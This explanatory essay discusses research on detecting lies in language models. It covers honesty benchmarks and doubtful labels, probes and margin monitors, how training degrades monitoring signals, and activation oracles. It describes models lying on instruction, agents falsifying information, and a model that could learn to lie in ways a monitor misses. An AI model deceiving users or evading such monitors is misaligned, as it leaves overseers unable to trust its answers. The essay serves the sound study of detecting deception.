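Role-play can also make it unclear whether a model is being dishonest. In a scenario from the MASK honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent who hides a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that everything was secure, but it also described the agent's posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. The benchmark would count the answer as dishonest, though the model may have been writing fiction without trying to deceive anyone.

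A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim. If the prompt changed Gemini's belief about its identity, then "I am Qwen" expresses a false belief and is not a lie.

Detecting known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent would make examples easier to collect. Smith and colleagues consider this promising, but it has the same ambiguities, because a statement is a known falsehood only if it contradicts something the model believes.

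Some existing labels are also doubtful. In one part of Liars' Bench, models get multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, and a wrong answer under pressure counts as a lie if the model answers correctly in harmless contexts. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key, and it disagreed for 34% of the replies labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest.

Asking the model about itself isn't a reliable alternative. Llama 3.3 70B's answers falsely confirmed four hidden behaviours on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, while the answers of two newer Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%.

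Cooney and colleagues tested some of their trained models' beliefs indirectly, for example by asking for a French translation of "Yesterday I went to the bakery", where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. In 78% of cases across such tasks, the models based on Qwen 3.6 27B used the gender they had been trained to assume. This is better evidence than a direct answer, but it is partly circular because researchers can include only lies whose underlying belief some method can already detect. The hardest lies to catch may therefore be missing from every test.

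National capitals avoid some of these difficulties, because researchers can ask for the capital of France in many neutral contexts and be fairly sure what the model believes. They would still have to show that the model recalls "Paris" in the run where it lies, since it could follow the instruction to lie by picking another French city without recalling "Paris".

### What a usable monitor would need

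A monitor has to cover facts for which nobody has computed a basin centre. Liang and colleagues partly addressed this by training a small network on questions about capitals to predict the margin directly from the hidden state. On questions about languages and continents, the network detected errors with an AUROC of 0.887, compared with 0.670 for output entropy. Its AUROC was 1.000 on languages, the same as entropy's, but only 0.620 on continents. A similar network trained on capitals to predict correctness reached only 0.576 on TruthfulQA.

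The monitor also needs a very low false-alarm rate, because lies are probably rare in ordinary use. Suppose a model lies once in every 1,000 answers, and the monitor catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest answers. In 100,000 answers, it would catch 90 of the 100 lies and wrongly flag 999 of the 99,900 honest answers. Only 90 of its 1,089 alarms, about 8%, would be correct.

*AgentDecept* (2026) shows how much the threshold matters. One of its probes, for agents that falsify information, had an excellent AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but 18.9% when it allowed them on 1%. The table applies several detection rates to the same 100,000 answers. The *AgentDecept* rows are approximate because that study counted deception per run and false alarms per turn.

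| Detector | Lies caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% detection, 1% false alarms | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 90% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Goldowsky-Dill probe, corrected | 73 | 999 | 6.8% |
| *AgentDecept* probe at 2% | 57 | 1,998 | 2.8% |
| *AgentDecept* probe at 1% | 19 | 999 | 1.9% |

Even if only 8% of the alarms are correct, they could help a reviewer choose which answers to investigate, since checking about 1% of the answers would find 90 of the 100 lies. But they would be a poor reason to block answers automatically. Cooney and colleagues similarly think that lie detectors could plausibly contribute to a wider audit, but that current ones are far from supporting confident claims about what a model believes.

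A margin monitor would do worse than the first row if it treated inventions and lies alike. If 10% of the answers were inventions and the monitor flagged them all, it would raise about 10,000 more alarms, and fewer than 1% of all its alarms would be for lies. The monitor could still be good at detecting missing knowledge.

The threshold also has to transfer to new kinds of lies, and the signal has to come from the hidden states of the model that lied. The *AgentDecept* probe instead read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash while that model replayed transcripts written by Gemini. This makes the method practical for models whose weights are private, but the probe can't detect a belief that left no trace in the transcript.

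### A signal that survives training

A monitor may also stop working if developers keep training the model. Liang and colleagues found this when they tried to build self-monitoring into their model. They added a small network, called a head, that used the last layer's hidden state to predict whether the answer would be correct. They trained the head on 300 questions, first alone and then together with the adapter that stored the codes. To protect the stored codes, they gave most of the weight in training to next-token prediction.

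The jointly trained head reached an AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.953 for a similar network trained on fixed hidden states. Joint training also lowered the margin's AUROC from 0.994 to 0.728. Margins before and after training correlated at only 0.30. Liang and colleagues conclude that training a model to monitor its knowledge also changes how the model represents that knowledge.

The damage may be limited to the last layer. In a second experiment, which used another adapter and a head that predicted the margin instead of correctness, the margin still worked well a few layers before the output. Liang and colleagues don't report layer-by-layer results for the first adapter, so training may have moved the useful signal without destroying it.

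The second head also gave high confidence to wrong answers when the prompt contradicted a learned code. Its average confidence in these cases was 1.000, the same as for ordinary recall, although only 56% of the answers were correct. A head that has learned to recognise familiar facts would probably give the same high confidence when a model lies about one of them.

Timing limits what the model itself could do with the signal. The margin became reliable only at layer 24 of 36. By then, according to Liang and colleagues, attention has mostly determined whether the model relies on memory or on the prompt. They suggest running the model twice, so that the second pass can use the signal from the first. An external monitor needs only one pass, because it can read the state at layer 24 or later and hold back the answer before the user sees it.

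Neither experiment trained the model to evade the monitor. Cooney and colleagues didn't do this with their detectors either, and they call it an important next step. If developers rewarded a model for answers the monitor didn't flag, it could learn to be honest or to lie in ways the monitor misses.

### Translating hidden states into text

Researchers could also use an activation oracle, a language model trained to explain another model's hidden states in words, which doesn't require stored centres. They could give it the state from just before "Lyon" and ask which city the original model considers the capital. In principle, this could reveal a belief that never affects the original model's visible behaviour, although Cooney and colleagues caution that it can be hard to get sufficiently reliable and general evidence this way.

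Activation oracles must also pass the same tests as a basin monitor. An oracle that answers "Paris" may have read the answer from the model's activations, or it may have detected only that the question was about France and supplied the answer from its own memory. Invented facts like the five-digit codes would help rule out the second explanation, because the oracle could not have memorised them. Researchers could teach a model the codes, train it to lie about some of them, and check whether the oracle reports the code the model learned or the one it is about to write.
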